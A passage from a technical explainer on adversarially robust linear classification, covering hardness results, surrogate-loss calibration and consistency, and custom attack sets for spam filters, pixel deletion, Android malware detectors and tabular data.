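3. Toss a coin. On heads, stop and keep the classifier. On tails, pick one of these examples at random, add it to the list and return to step 1.

The list may come to include an example that even the best classifier gets wrong, which would mislead the online learner. But if the current classifier makes over 10% more errors than the best one, at least one in eleven of its errors must be on examples that the best classifier gets right. If every pick is one of these, the online learner can make at most M mistakes, so it must find a good classifier within M rounds. Such a run is very unlikely, so the algorithm repeats the whole procedure enough times to expect one, and keeps the best classifier it has seen.

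The number of repetitions is exponential in M, so the running time is a polynomial in d times 2^(O(1/ε²)) for an ℓ2 attack. For an ℓ∞ attack it is d^(O(1/ε²)), because M then contains a factor of log d. Ignoring the constants, a budget of ε = 0.1 gives a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for ℓ2, and 784¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁹, for ℓ∞ on images of 784 pixels. The algorithm is therefore only of theoretical interest unless the budget is large.

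### Why no one expects a fast algorithm

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that these running times are close to the best possible for a *proper* learner, one that must output a linear classifier. The proofs assume widely believed conjectures about 3SAT, a standard logic problem. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The other is a stronger version, which states that even finding an approximate solution takes exponential time.

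| Attack | Running time that is enough | Running time that is not enough | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 2^(O(1/ε²)) × polynomial | 2^((1/ε)^1.99) × polynomial | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| ℓ∞ | d^(O(1/ε²)) | d^(o(1/ε²)), even times any function of 1/ε | the stronger version |

The ℓ2 lower bound comes from an earlier paper, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019). That bound applies to learners that come within any constant factor of the best error, while the ℓ∞ bound applies to those that come within a factor of 1.5.

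Learning can be this hard because each training example places a condition on the weights, and together these conditions can encode a hard problem. The 2019 paper uses the problem of finding a clique, a group of k points in a network that are all connected to one another. Each point has a weight, equal to 1/√k if it belongs to the group and zero otherwise. For each pair of points that are not connected, a training example requires their two weights to sum to at most 1/√k. A group that contains such a pair violates this condition, because the two weights sum to 2/√k. With some further conditions, an algorithm that quickly found the best robust classifier would also quickly find cliques. The margins in this construction are of order 1/√k, which is why small budgets correspond to hard problems.

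The lower bounds don't apply to an *improper* learner, which may output any rule. The best improper methods that the 2019 paper cites take time exponential in 1/ε, while the proper method takes time exponential in 1/ε². But they need a number of examples exponential in 1/ε, compared with about 1/ε² for the proper method. Their guarantees cover only standard (non-adversarial) error, so the resulting classifier may not be robust.

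### What a convex loss does near the boundary

In practice, developers minimise a surrogate loss. A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every sequence of classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum, the 0-1 risk also approaches its own minimum. Calibration is a version of this property for one input at a time, where the only choice is the score the classifier gives that input.

Without an attacker, the usual surrogates pass this test. Suppose an input is positive with probability q. If φ is the surrogate loss, a classifier that gives the input a score of s has an average loss of

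q φ(s) + (1 − q) φ(−s).

For the logistic loss this is lowest at s = ln(q/(1 − q)), which is positive exactly when q is above ½, so minimising the loss gives the more likely label. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that, when the classifier can take any shape, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a well-defined negative slope at zero.

In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated for the adversarial 0-1 loss. Their proof applies to an ℓ2 attacker and linear classifiers with no offset and weights of Euclidean length 1.

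The problem arises at inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. If the score is above ε or below −ε, the classifier is right about half the time. If the score is between −ε and ε, the attacker can push the input across the boundary whichever label it has, so the classifier is always wrong. Yet a score of zero, which falls in this range, is always among the best for a convex loss φ, because the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is never below φ(0).

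The table shows the average losses at such an input when ε is 0.2. The logistic loss includes the attack, which lowers every margin by 0.2. The last column shows a clipped loss, which is 1 for margins up to 0.2, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of 0.5, and stays at 0 for larger margins.

| Score | Adversarial 0-1 loss | Logistic loss | Clipped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.798 | 1 |
| 0.1 or −0.1 | 1 | 0.799 | 1 |
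| 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.5 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.5 |

The logistic loss is lowest where the adversarial 0-1 loss is highest. The clipped loss ranks the scores correctly, but it isn't convex.

This can double a classifier's adversarial error. Suppose half of all inputs are at (1, 0), with labels decided by a coin toss, and the other half are at (0, 1) and always positive. Training with any of the usual convex losses produces the direction (0, 1), because that direction gives the ambiguous inputs a score of zero and the positive ones the highest possible score. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.2 can then make the classifier wrong on every ambiguous input, so the adversarial error is 50%. The weights (0.6, 0.8) put both groups more than 0.2 from the hyperplane, so the adversarial error is 25%, the lowest possible.

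Bao and colleagues also compared two losses on a small two-dimensional data set with a budget of 0.1. With a shifted hinge loss, 10.4% of the inputs were close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across it. With a shifted ramp loss, which has the same shape as the clipped loss above, only 1.2% were. The hinge loss gave the lower standard error.

Convex losses can be calibrated if no inputs are ambiguous. Massart's noise condition rules out ambiguous inputs by requiring the probability of a positive label to differ from ½ by at least a fixed amount at every input.

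### The corrections

In the published version of their paper, Bao and colleagues used a wrong definition of calibration and claimed that calibration always implies consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. Bao and colleagues then rewrote their paper as a corrigendum, which keeps the main results with small changes and adds the result for Massart's condition.

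Calibration isn't enough for consistency because it treats each input separately. A linear classifier has only one weight vector, so improving the score at one input can worsen it at another. Minimising the surrogate risk trades these scores off against each other, and a different trade-off may minimise the adversarial error. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues proved consistency for several families of surrogates under extra assumptions, in particular that some classifier of the chosen kind fits the data well enough. They also concluded that many common surrogates have no guarantee of consistency. In simulations by Bao and colleagues, calibrated losses seemed consistent even on some data that these assumptions don't cover, but there is still no full description of when this happens.

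Consistency concerns only the limit, but in practice training always stops short of the exact minimum. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) therefore studies bounds on how far a classifier's error can be above its minimum when its surrogate risk is a given amount above its own minimum. Zhong shows that no useful bound of this kind can hold for every distribution when the surrogate is a convex loss evaluated at the worst point of the ball, as in adversarial training, but the clipped loss does have such bounds.

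But replacing the convex loss with the clipped one brings back the computational problem. The clipped loss in the table is always at least the adversarial 0-1 loss at a budget of 0.2 and at most the adversarial 0-1 loss at a budget of 0.5. Minimising it exactly would therefore give a classifier whose adversarial error at 0.2 is no higher than the lowest possible at 0.5. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that this kind of guarantee is computationally hard to achieve. If their assumptions are right, no algorithm can minimise clipped losses on every data set in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

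### Classifiers of any shape

Some of these failures come from the limits of a single weight vector, so a more flexible classifier might avoid them. Without an attacker, the classifier with the lowest error is the Bayes classifier, which predicts the more likely label at each input. The adversarial Bayes classifier is the one with the lowest adversarial error. Its predictions can't be chosen one input at a time, because the prediction at any point affects the error on all inputs within ε of it.

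A minimax theorem makes the problem easier to analyse. Let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of the positive and negative inputs. Suppose the attacker has to act first and change them into new distributions P₊′ and P₋′ by moving each input by at most ε. The developer then picks the best classifier for the new distributions. The theorem states that

lowest adversarial error = max over P₊′, P₋′ of the lowest standard error on P₊′ and P₋′.

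The left side is at least as large as the right, because any way of moving the inputs is one of the attacks the classifier is tested against. Pydi and Jog, and Frank and Niles-Weed, proved the harder part, which is that the attacker does just as well acting first as acting second. Bhagoji and colleagues used an attacker that acts first when they moved the centres of two Gaussian classes towards each other.

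The same theorem holds for surrogate risks. Frank also proves that an attack optimal for the surrogate is optimal for the adversarial error, so one can study the classes after the attack as if they were ordinary data. Ambiguous inputs again cause the difficulty, and now the attacker can create them by making the two classes overlap.

Meunier and colleagues proved in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution under attack, even when the classifier can be any function. Frank and Niles-Weed then proved that a loss is consistent for every distribution if and only if the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is below φ(0) for some score s. A convex loss never meets this condition. The shift of 0.2 in the clipped loss can be removed here because the attack is now part of the risk. Without the shift, the clipped loss meets the condition because it is 1 at zero and averages ½ at scores of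 0.3 and −0.3.

### Two identical classes on a small ball

The standard counterexample has two equally common classes, both spread evenly over a ball of radius ε around the origin, so the inputs carry no information about the label. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has an adversarial error of 50%, which is the lowest possible.

A classifier could have a score of 1/n everywhere except at the origin, where its score is −1/n. Every input is within ε of the origin, so the attacker can move each positive input there and make the classifier wrong. The negative inputs already have a positive score, so the classifier gets them wrong without any attack, and its adversarial error is 100%.

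The surrogate risk hardly registers this. The worst margin for every input is −1/n, so the adversarial risk is φ(−1/n), which approaches the minimum, φ(0), as n grows:

| Classifier | Adversarial logistic risk | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 1.313 | 100% |
| n = 10 | 0.744 | 100% |
| n = 100 | 0.698 | 100% |
| score of 0.01 everywhere | 0.693 | 50% |

The scores are so close to zero that changing their sign barely affects the logistic loss. With the clipped loss, the risk would be 1 for every n, while a constant score of 0.3 would reduce it to ½.

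A linear classifier can fail in the same way as the contrived classifier with an exception at a single point. If its hyperplane passes through the origin, every input is close enough for the attacker to push it across, so the adversarial error is again 100%. Yet as the weights shrink towards zero, the adversarial logistic risk approaches its minimum of 0.693.

### How unusual is the failure?

Frank considers such distributions atypical. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, losses such as the logistic and hinge are consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is essentially unique. There can still be several best classifiers, provided they differ only in a region where relabelling any part leaves the adversarial error unchanged. The counterexample fails this condition because "always positive" and "always negative" are both best, but a classifier that predicts positive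 on some inputs and negative on others can have an adversarial error of 100%.

An equivalent condition is that, after some optimal attack, the inputs at which both classes are equally likely have total probability zero. For example, suppose two equally common classes have a single feature, centred at −0.5 for one class and 0.5 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. The optimal attack moves each class towards the other by ε. If ε is below 0.5, the classes are equally likely only at the midpoint, so the logistic loss is consistent. At ε = 0.5, the attack makes the classes identical, and the loss is no longer consistent.

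The guarantee weakens well before that point. Without an attack, about 14% of inputs have a probability between 45% and 55% of being positive. After the optimal attack, this share rises to 18% at a budget of 0.1 and 68% at a budget of 0.4. The more such inputs there are, the closer the surrogate risk has to be to its minimum before we can infer much from it about the adversarial error.

Frank quantifies this for the case where, after an optimal attack, the probability of a positive label is always at least a distance a from ½. For the logistic loss, a classifier's adversarial error exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times the amount by which its logistic risk exceeds its own minimum. The constant is about 20 for a = 0.25 and about 520 for a = 0.05. For these bounds to guarantee an adversarial error within one percentage point of the best, the logistic risk must be within 0.0005 of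 its minimum when a = 0.25 and within 0.00002 when a = 0.05. Frank also proves a slower rate that holds whenever the best classifier is essentially unique, but doesn't know whether any of these bounds are the best possible.

It is also unclear which data satisfy the condition after an attack. Even if the probability of each class is never close to 1/2 for any input in the original data, the condition may fail after an attack, because the attacker can mix inputs from the two classes.

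### Training a robust logistic regression

Most of Frank's results assume that the classifier can be any function, so they apply to logistic regression only where a linear score is good enough. A linear score is good enough for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, because after the optimal attack they are still Gaussian and the log-odds of the label are linear in x. With enough data, a robust logistic regression therefore reaches the lowest adversarial error of any classifier, provided the attacker can't make the classes identical.

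For other data, a developer can still get a guarantee from the loss itself. Whenever an attack succeeds, the worst margin is zero or below, so the logistic loss there is at least ln 2. It follows that

adversarial error ≤ adversarial logistic risk / 0.693

for every classifier and every distribution. A risk of 0.01 guarantees an adversarial error of at most 1.4%. When the data are robustly separable, training can bring the risk as close to zero as the developer likes.

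The developer can also exactly measure a finished linear model's adversarial error on test data. The remaining uncertainty is whether another linear classifier would do much better. In the test on handwritten 0s and 1s, the robust model had an adversarial error of about 2%, so no other classifier could have beaten it by more than about two percentage points on those images.

Minimising a substitute can leave adversarial error further from its minimum when the classes overlap or the budget is large. A simple check is to compare the model's adversarial error with that of a classifier that always predicts the more common class. If the model does worse, as the linear classifier did on the small ball, its hyperplane splits inputs that would be better kept on one side.

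A developer could then try to improve the weights by gradient descent on a clipped loss, and keep the result if it has a lower adversarial error on held-out data. This may not work if the descent starts from the logistic solution. In the example with ambiguous inputs at (1, 0), those inputs lie on the hyperplane, where the clipped loss has zero gradient, so the weights don't change. Starting from several random directions would solve the problem with two features, but with hundreds of features there may be far too many directions to try.

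## What if the attacker is not confined to a norm ball?

A spammer can easily add "meeting" to an advertisement but can't delete the name of the product. Someone who disguises a malicious app has to keep it working. A loan applicant can ask for a smaller sum but can't change their age. The changes available to these attackers don't form a norm ball, but the exact analysis of linear classifiers doesn't require one.

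### Any bounded set of changes

Let S be the set of changes δ that the attacker can make, and suppose that S is bounded and includes its boundary. The attacker can lower a margin m to m − h, where

h = max over δ in S of −y(w·δ).

When S is a norm ball, h is ε‖w‖_*. For any other set, the worst-case loss is still ℓ(m − h), and adversarial training with a convex loss is still convex, because the proof does not depend on S being a ball.

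Several useful sets have simple formulas. The examples use a spam message (y = +1) and the toy filter, which gives "prize" a weight of 3 and "meeting" a weight of −4.

- If feature j can move by up to εⱼ in either direction, S is a box. The attacker picks the worse end for each feature, so h = Σⱼ εⱼ|wⱼ|. With limits of ½ for "prize" and 2 for "meeting", h is 1.5 + 8 = 9.5.
- If S is the ellipsoid δᵀA⁻¹δ ≤ 1, where the matrix A sets its widths and tilt, then h = √(wᵀAw). An ellipsoid is a stretched ℓ2 ball, and stretching the ball has the same effect on h as stretching the weights. With half-widths of ½ and 2 along the axes, h is √(1.5² + 8²) ≈ 8.1.
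- If the attacker can raise feature j by up to uⱼ but never lower it, then h = Σⱼ uⱼ max(0, −ywⱼ). Adding "prize" only hurts the spammer, so with a limit of one extra copy of each word, h is 4.
- If each unit added to feature j costs aⱼ and the attacker can spend B in total, then h is B times the largest value of max(0, −ywⱼ)/aⱼ. If "meeting" costs 2 and the spammer can spend 1, h is 2.

Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the set of perturbations the attacker is allowed. The email with two "prizes" has a margin of 5, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 1 can lower it to −2, so the filter misses the email. A spammer who can add one copy of each word but remove none can lower the margin only to 1, so the filter still catches the email.

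One-sided sets also affect the two classes differently. Adding one copy of each word to a legitimate email can raise its score by 3, not 4. A developer who thinks nobody will disguise legitimate mail can set h to zero for that class.

S has to be bounded. If spammers can add any number of words, h is infinite whenever a weight is negative. The only linear filters that withstand such spammers have no negative weights, so they never treat a word as evidence that a message is legitimate.

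With the hinge loss, training against a box or a one-sided set is a linear program, and training against an ellipsoid is a second-order cone program. The formulas for boxes and one-sided sets remain exact for whole word counts if the limits are whole numbers, because the worst change is at a corner of the set. If some words count more than others toward the attacker's total limit, finding the worst whole-word change is the knapsack problem of Dalvi and colleagues, and the formula gives only an upper bound on the damage.

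### Deleting features

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) studies an attacker who sets K features of each input to zero. This model is also meant to cover features lost by accident, such as when a camera pixel fails, or when a word like "hurricane" is a strong sign of spam one month and disappears from spam the next.

The set S now depends on the input, since an attacker can't delete a word that isn't there. Deleting an absent word changes nothing, so K is in effect an upper limit. Feature j contributes cⱼ = ywⱼxⱼ to the margin, so the attacker sorts the contributions and deletes the K largest. Suppose four words in a spam message contribute 3, 2.5, 1 and −1, and the offset is −1. The margin is 4.5, and deleting the two largest contributors lowers it by 5.5, to −1.

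To train against this attacker, the developer has to minimise over the weights a loss that contains a maximum over deletions. Globerson and Roweis used linear programming duality to replace the maximum with a minimum. For any number z,

sum of the K largest contributions ≤ Kz + Σⱼ max(0, cⱼ − z),

because each deleted feature contributes at most z plus any excess over z. The two sides are equal when z lies between the K-th largest contribution and the next one. In the example, z = 2 gives 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, which is exact, while z = 0 gives 6.5. The smallest value of the right-hand side is therefore the attacker's damage, and the developer can minimise over z and the weights together:

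minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + Kzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ − zᵢ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Here ξᵢ is the worst-case hinge loss of example i, vᵢⱼ is the excess of feature j over zᵢ, and C sets how much the losses count relative to the penalty on the weights. The offset is the weight of a constant feature that the attacker can't delete. The training problem is a quadratic program, like that of an ordinary support vector machine, but much larger. Training on 100 images of 784 pixels requires 78,400 variables vᵢⱼ. Globerson and Roweis considered the method, which they called FDROP, feasible for about a thousand examples with a thousand features.

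The program's dual shows that FDROP's weight vector, like an ordinary support vector machine's, is a weighted sum of training examples, except that the attacker has deleted some features from those examples and partly deleted others.

They also considered a weaker attacker who must delete the same K features from every input. Training is still convex, but they knew of no faster way to find the worst set of features than to try them all. With 57 features and K = 10, there are about 43 billion sets.

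The digit experiments used 12 pairs of MNIST digits that were hard for a support vector machine to distinguish, with 50 training images per digit. Globerson and Roweis deleted up to 150 pixels from each of 300 test images and repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data. As more pixels were deleted, FDROP's error rose more slowly than the support vector machine's. For 4s and 7s with 50 pixels deleted, increasing K improved the results up to K = 25.

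The spam experiments used two collections, again with only 50 training emails:

| Collection | Emails | Share of spam | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBase, a public data set | 4,601 | 39.4% | 57 | FDROP did better even with nothing deleted |
| one researcher's mailbox | 5,000 | 40% | 185 | FDROP did better with up to 20 features deleted |

Beyond 20 deletions, both methods did no better on the mailbox than a filter that gives every email the more common label.

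These results are better evidence about faults than about attackers, because the features deleted at test time were chosen at random. The researchers also chose K using held-out data with the same number of deletions as the test data, which a developer facing a real spammer couldn't do. Deletion also doesn't cover adding innocent words to a message, which was spammers' main trick in 2004.

A large K can also change the true label. When the worst-case attacker deleted 50 pixels, a 5 looked much like a 3, and an 8 like a 5.

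### Features with different values

Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, assigned each feature a value and let the attacker delete any set of features whose values add up to at most N. Finding the worst set is again a knapsack problem, so they also allowed the attacker to delete part of a feature, and proved that the worst attack never needs to do this to more than one feature. Training then becomes a linear program of manageable size, which is exact if every assigned value is 0 or 1 and otherwise slightly overestimates the loss.

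Dekel and Shamir replaced the usual penalty on squared weights with a limit on the size of each weight, ‖w‖_∞ ≤ C. A squared penalty lets a classifier put a large weight on one very informative feature, and the attacker deletes that feature first.

They illustrated this with 1,000 artificial examples that had 20 ordinary features and 20% wrong labels. They then added two features that were exact copies of the label, giving each a value of 10 and each ordinary feature a value of 1. Deleting one copy at test time caused no errors for either their method or a support vector machine. Deleting both copies raised the support vector machine's error to 47.7%, barely better than guessing, while their method, trained with N = 20, had an error of 22%, close to the best possible.

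*Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009), the longer version of the paper, tests the method against an attacker who deletes the most damaging features first. It compares the method with a support vector machine and with a faster version of FDROP from *Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues). On all 45 pairs of digits in two collections, the new method did clearly better than both. On spam and tumour data, it beat the support vector machine but only matched FDROP. Dekel and colleagues attributed the difference to redundancy in images, where many pixels can stand in for one another.

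The digit results also depend on the values assigned to the pixels. When every pixel had a value of 1, even a small N let the attacker ruin all the classifiers on MNIST. The researchers therefore gave informative pixels higher values, so that deleting them used up more of N. That is reasonable if a developer can protect the important pixels, for instance with a more reliable sensor. A spammer, though, may be able to change the most informative words as easily as any others.

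### Bounded weights against Android malware

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin is a linear support vector machine whose features each record whether an app requests a certain permission, calls a certain system function or contains a certain web address.

The attack set contains only changes that leave the malware working. The attacker can add any feature, since an unused permission does not break the app. The attacker can also remove features found in the code, but not those in the manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components, because removing a permission the app needs would break it. To find the worst attack, one goes through the weights from the largest absolute value down and makes every allowed change that lowers the score.

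Each change flips one binary feature, so K changes lower the score by at most K‖w‖_∞. Demontis and colleagues therefore added upper and lower bounds on the weights to the usual training problem and called the result Sec-SVM. The problem stays convex with these bounds. They chose the bounds by weighing detection without an attack against detection under simulated attacks.

The dataset contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, the detectors trained on 30,000 apps, using the 10,000 most informative of over a million features. All detection rates are for a threshold that flags 1% of benign apps. Without an attack, Sec-SVM and the ordinary support vector machine did nearly as well as the best model tested, which caught over 96% of the malware. When the attacker knew the weights, changing two features lowered the ordinary model's detection rate to 60%, while lowering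 Sec-SVM's to the same level took fifteen changes. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary model and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

A more recent test was much harder. A 2025 competition trained detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017–2019 and tested them on malware from 2020–2022, using up to 1.46 million features. The attacker could query the detectors without limit and see their confidence scores. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, report the share of malware detected by Drebin, by Sec-SVM and by their own winning entry, a sequence of adversarially trained neural networks:

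| Changed features | Drebin | Sec-SVM | DeepTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.3% | 75.4% | 78.3% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 15.0% | 43.3% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 33.8% |
| 100 | 0% | 5.4% | 19.9% |

Bounding the weights still helped a great deal compared with the ordinary model, but Sec-SVM missed 85% of the malware after 25 changes.

### Spread the weights or concentrate them?

Demontis and colleagues concluded that security conflicts with sparsity, because an attacker can evade a model that relies on a few large weights by changing a few features. Yet in the Gaussian example with one strong feature and 300 weak ones, the best defence against an ℓ∞ attacker was to ignore the weak features. The conclusions differ because an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature, but only by a limited amount.

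Suppose that one strong feature equals y and 100 weak features each equal 0.1y. One classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. Another gives all 101 features a weight of 1/11. Both have a margin of 1 on every input, and dividing it by the dual norm gives the smallest successful change:

| | Strong feature only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 1 | 0.09 |
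| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 9.2 |
| Smallest ℓ1 change that causes an error | 1 | 11 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ change that causes an error | 1 | 0.11 |

Spreading the weight equally means an ℓ1 attacker must make a total change eleven times as large, because changing any one feature now has little effect. But the equal-weight classifier relies mostly on weak features, and an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse all of them by changing each one by 0.11.

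Spreading the weight has no such drawback when the features are equally strong. If all 101 features equalled y, equal weights of 1/101 would raise the smallest ℓ1 change to 101 and leave the smallest ℓ∞ change at 1. Consistent with this, Dekel and colleagues' method gained most on data with many redundant features.

An app either has a permission or doesn't, so an attacker can't change every feature slightly. Spreading the weights evenly therefore makes sense. It also agrees with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, in which a penalty on ‖w‖_∞ is the exact defence against an ℓ1 attacker with a shared budget. For images, an attacker can faintly alter every pixel, so dropping the weak features is safer.

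### The case for the ball

A norm and a budget fully specify the allowed attacks, so researchers can compare classifiers tested in different laboratories. To define a realistic attack set, a team must decide how to weight each change and which changes to allow, and two teams will rarely make the same decisions. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) considers only attacks on feature vectors, partly because they allow controlled evaluation.

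A ball can also give a valid guarantee against a realistic attacker, provided that it contains every change the attacker can make.

Exactness is a weaker argument for the ball when the classifier is linear, since boxes, ellipsoids and one-sided sets have exact formulas too.

### The case against it

A ball large enough to contain every real attack usually also contains many impossible ones, and making a classifier resist them may reduce its accuracy. A smaller ball can miss easy attacks. For example, adding 200 innocent words to an email takes a spammer almost no effort but is a large ℓ1 change.

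The mismatch is especially clear for tabular data, such as loan applications. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, considers norm limits less effective for tabular data than for images. A small change usually leaves a photograph plausible, but it can make a table break a rule that a clerk or database would check.

Take a lender's classifier that uses an applicant's salary, other income and total income, with weights 2, 1 and −1. If the applicant can misstate each figure by up to one unit, the formula for a box gives h = 4. But the figures have to add up, so δ₃ = δ₁ + δ₂, and

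w·δ = 2δ₁ + δ₂ − (δ₁ + δ₂) = δ₁.

The applicant can shift the score by only 1, a quarter of the shift the box allows. With linear rules like this one, finding h is a linear program, and a developer can build it into training by duality, as Globerson and Roweis did for deletions. Features the applicant can't change, such as age, get a limit of zero. Other rules, such as "if this field is filled in, that one must be too", can make h hard to compute, although training remains convex in the weights.

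Recent attacks on neural networks for tabular data add such rules while still using norms. *CaFA* (2025) measures the attacker's effort by the number of features changed and by the largest change to any feature as a fraction of that feature's range. It restricts features to permitted values, then adjusts the altered row to satisfy the relations between columns. *TabAttackBench* (2025) describes other attacks that respect feature constraints or stay within a financial budget.

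In malware detection, an altered feature vector may not correspond to any app. Adding one feature to a real app often brings others with it, and a careless change stops the app from working. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) examined ten earlier attacks on Android apps and found that many broke the apps. Earlier tests had mostly checked only that an altered app could be installed and opened, so they overestimated how often the attacks succeeded. Scano and colleagues also built an attack that preserved the apps' behaviour and still cut detections by commercial scanners roughly in half.

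The 2025 competition also included attacks on the apps themselves, with at most 100 features changed. DeepTrust detected 77.7% of the altered malware, compared with 19.9% when the attacker could edit the feature vectors directly. The gap was much smaller for the linear models, with Sec-SVM at 11.7% and Drebin at 3.8%. The attacker who altered real apps also knew nothing about the detectors, so realism may not be the only reason for the gap.

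Real attackers also react to the defence, whereas the ball stays the same. Making the set of allowed changes more realistic doesn't solve this, because the developer still has to choose a model of the attacker before the attacker responds. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, for example, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues designed support vector machines for two such models, one of which permits arbitrary corruption of the data.

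Demontis and colleagues found that when their simulated attacker changed enough features to imitate benign apps, malicious and benign apps had almost the same feature vectors, so no choice of weights or learning method could have separated them well. The remedy is to find features that are harder to fake. Dekel and colleagues expected spammers to corrupt one feature after another until spam filters also needed new ones. A robust filter lasts longer before its developer has to design those features and retrain it.
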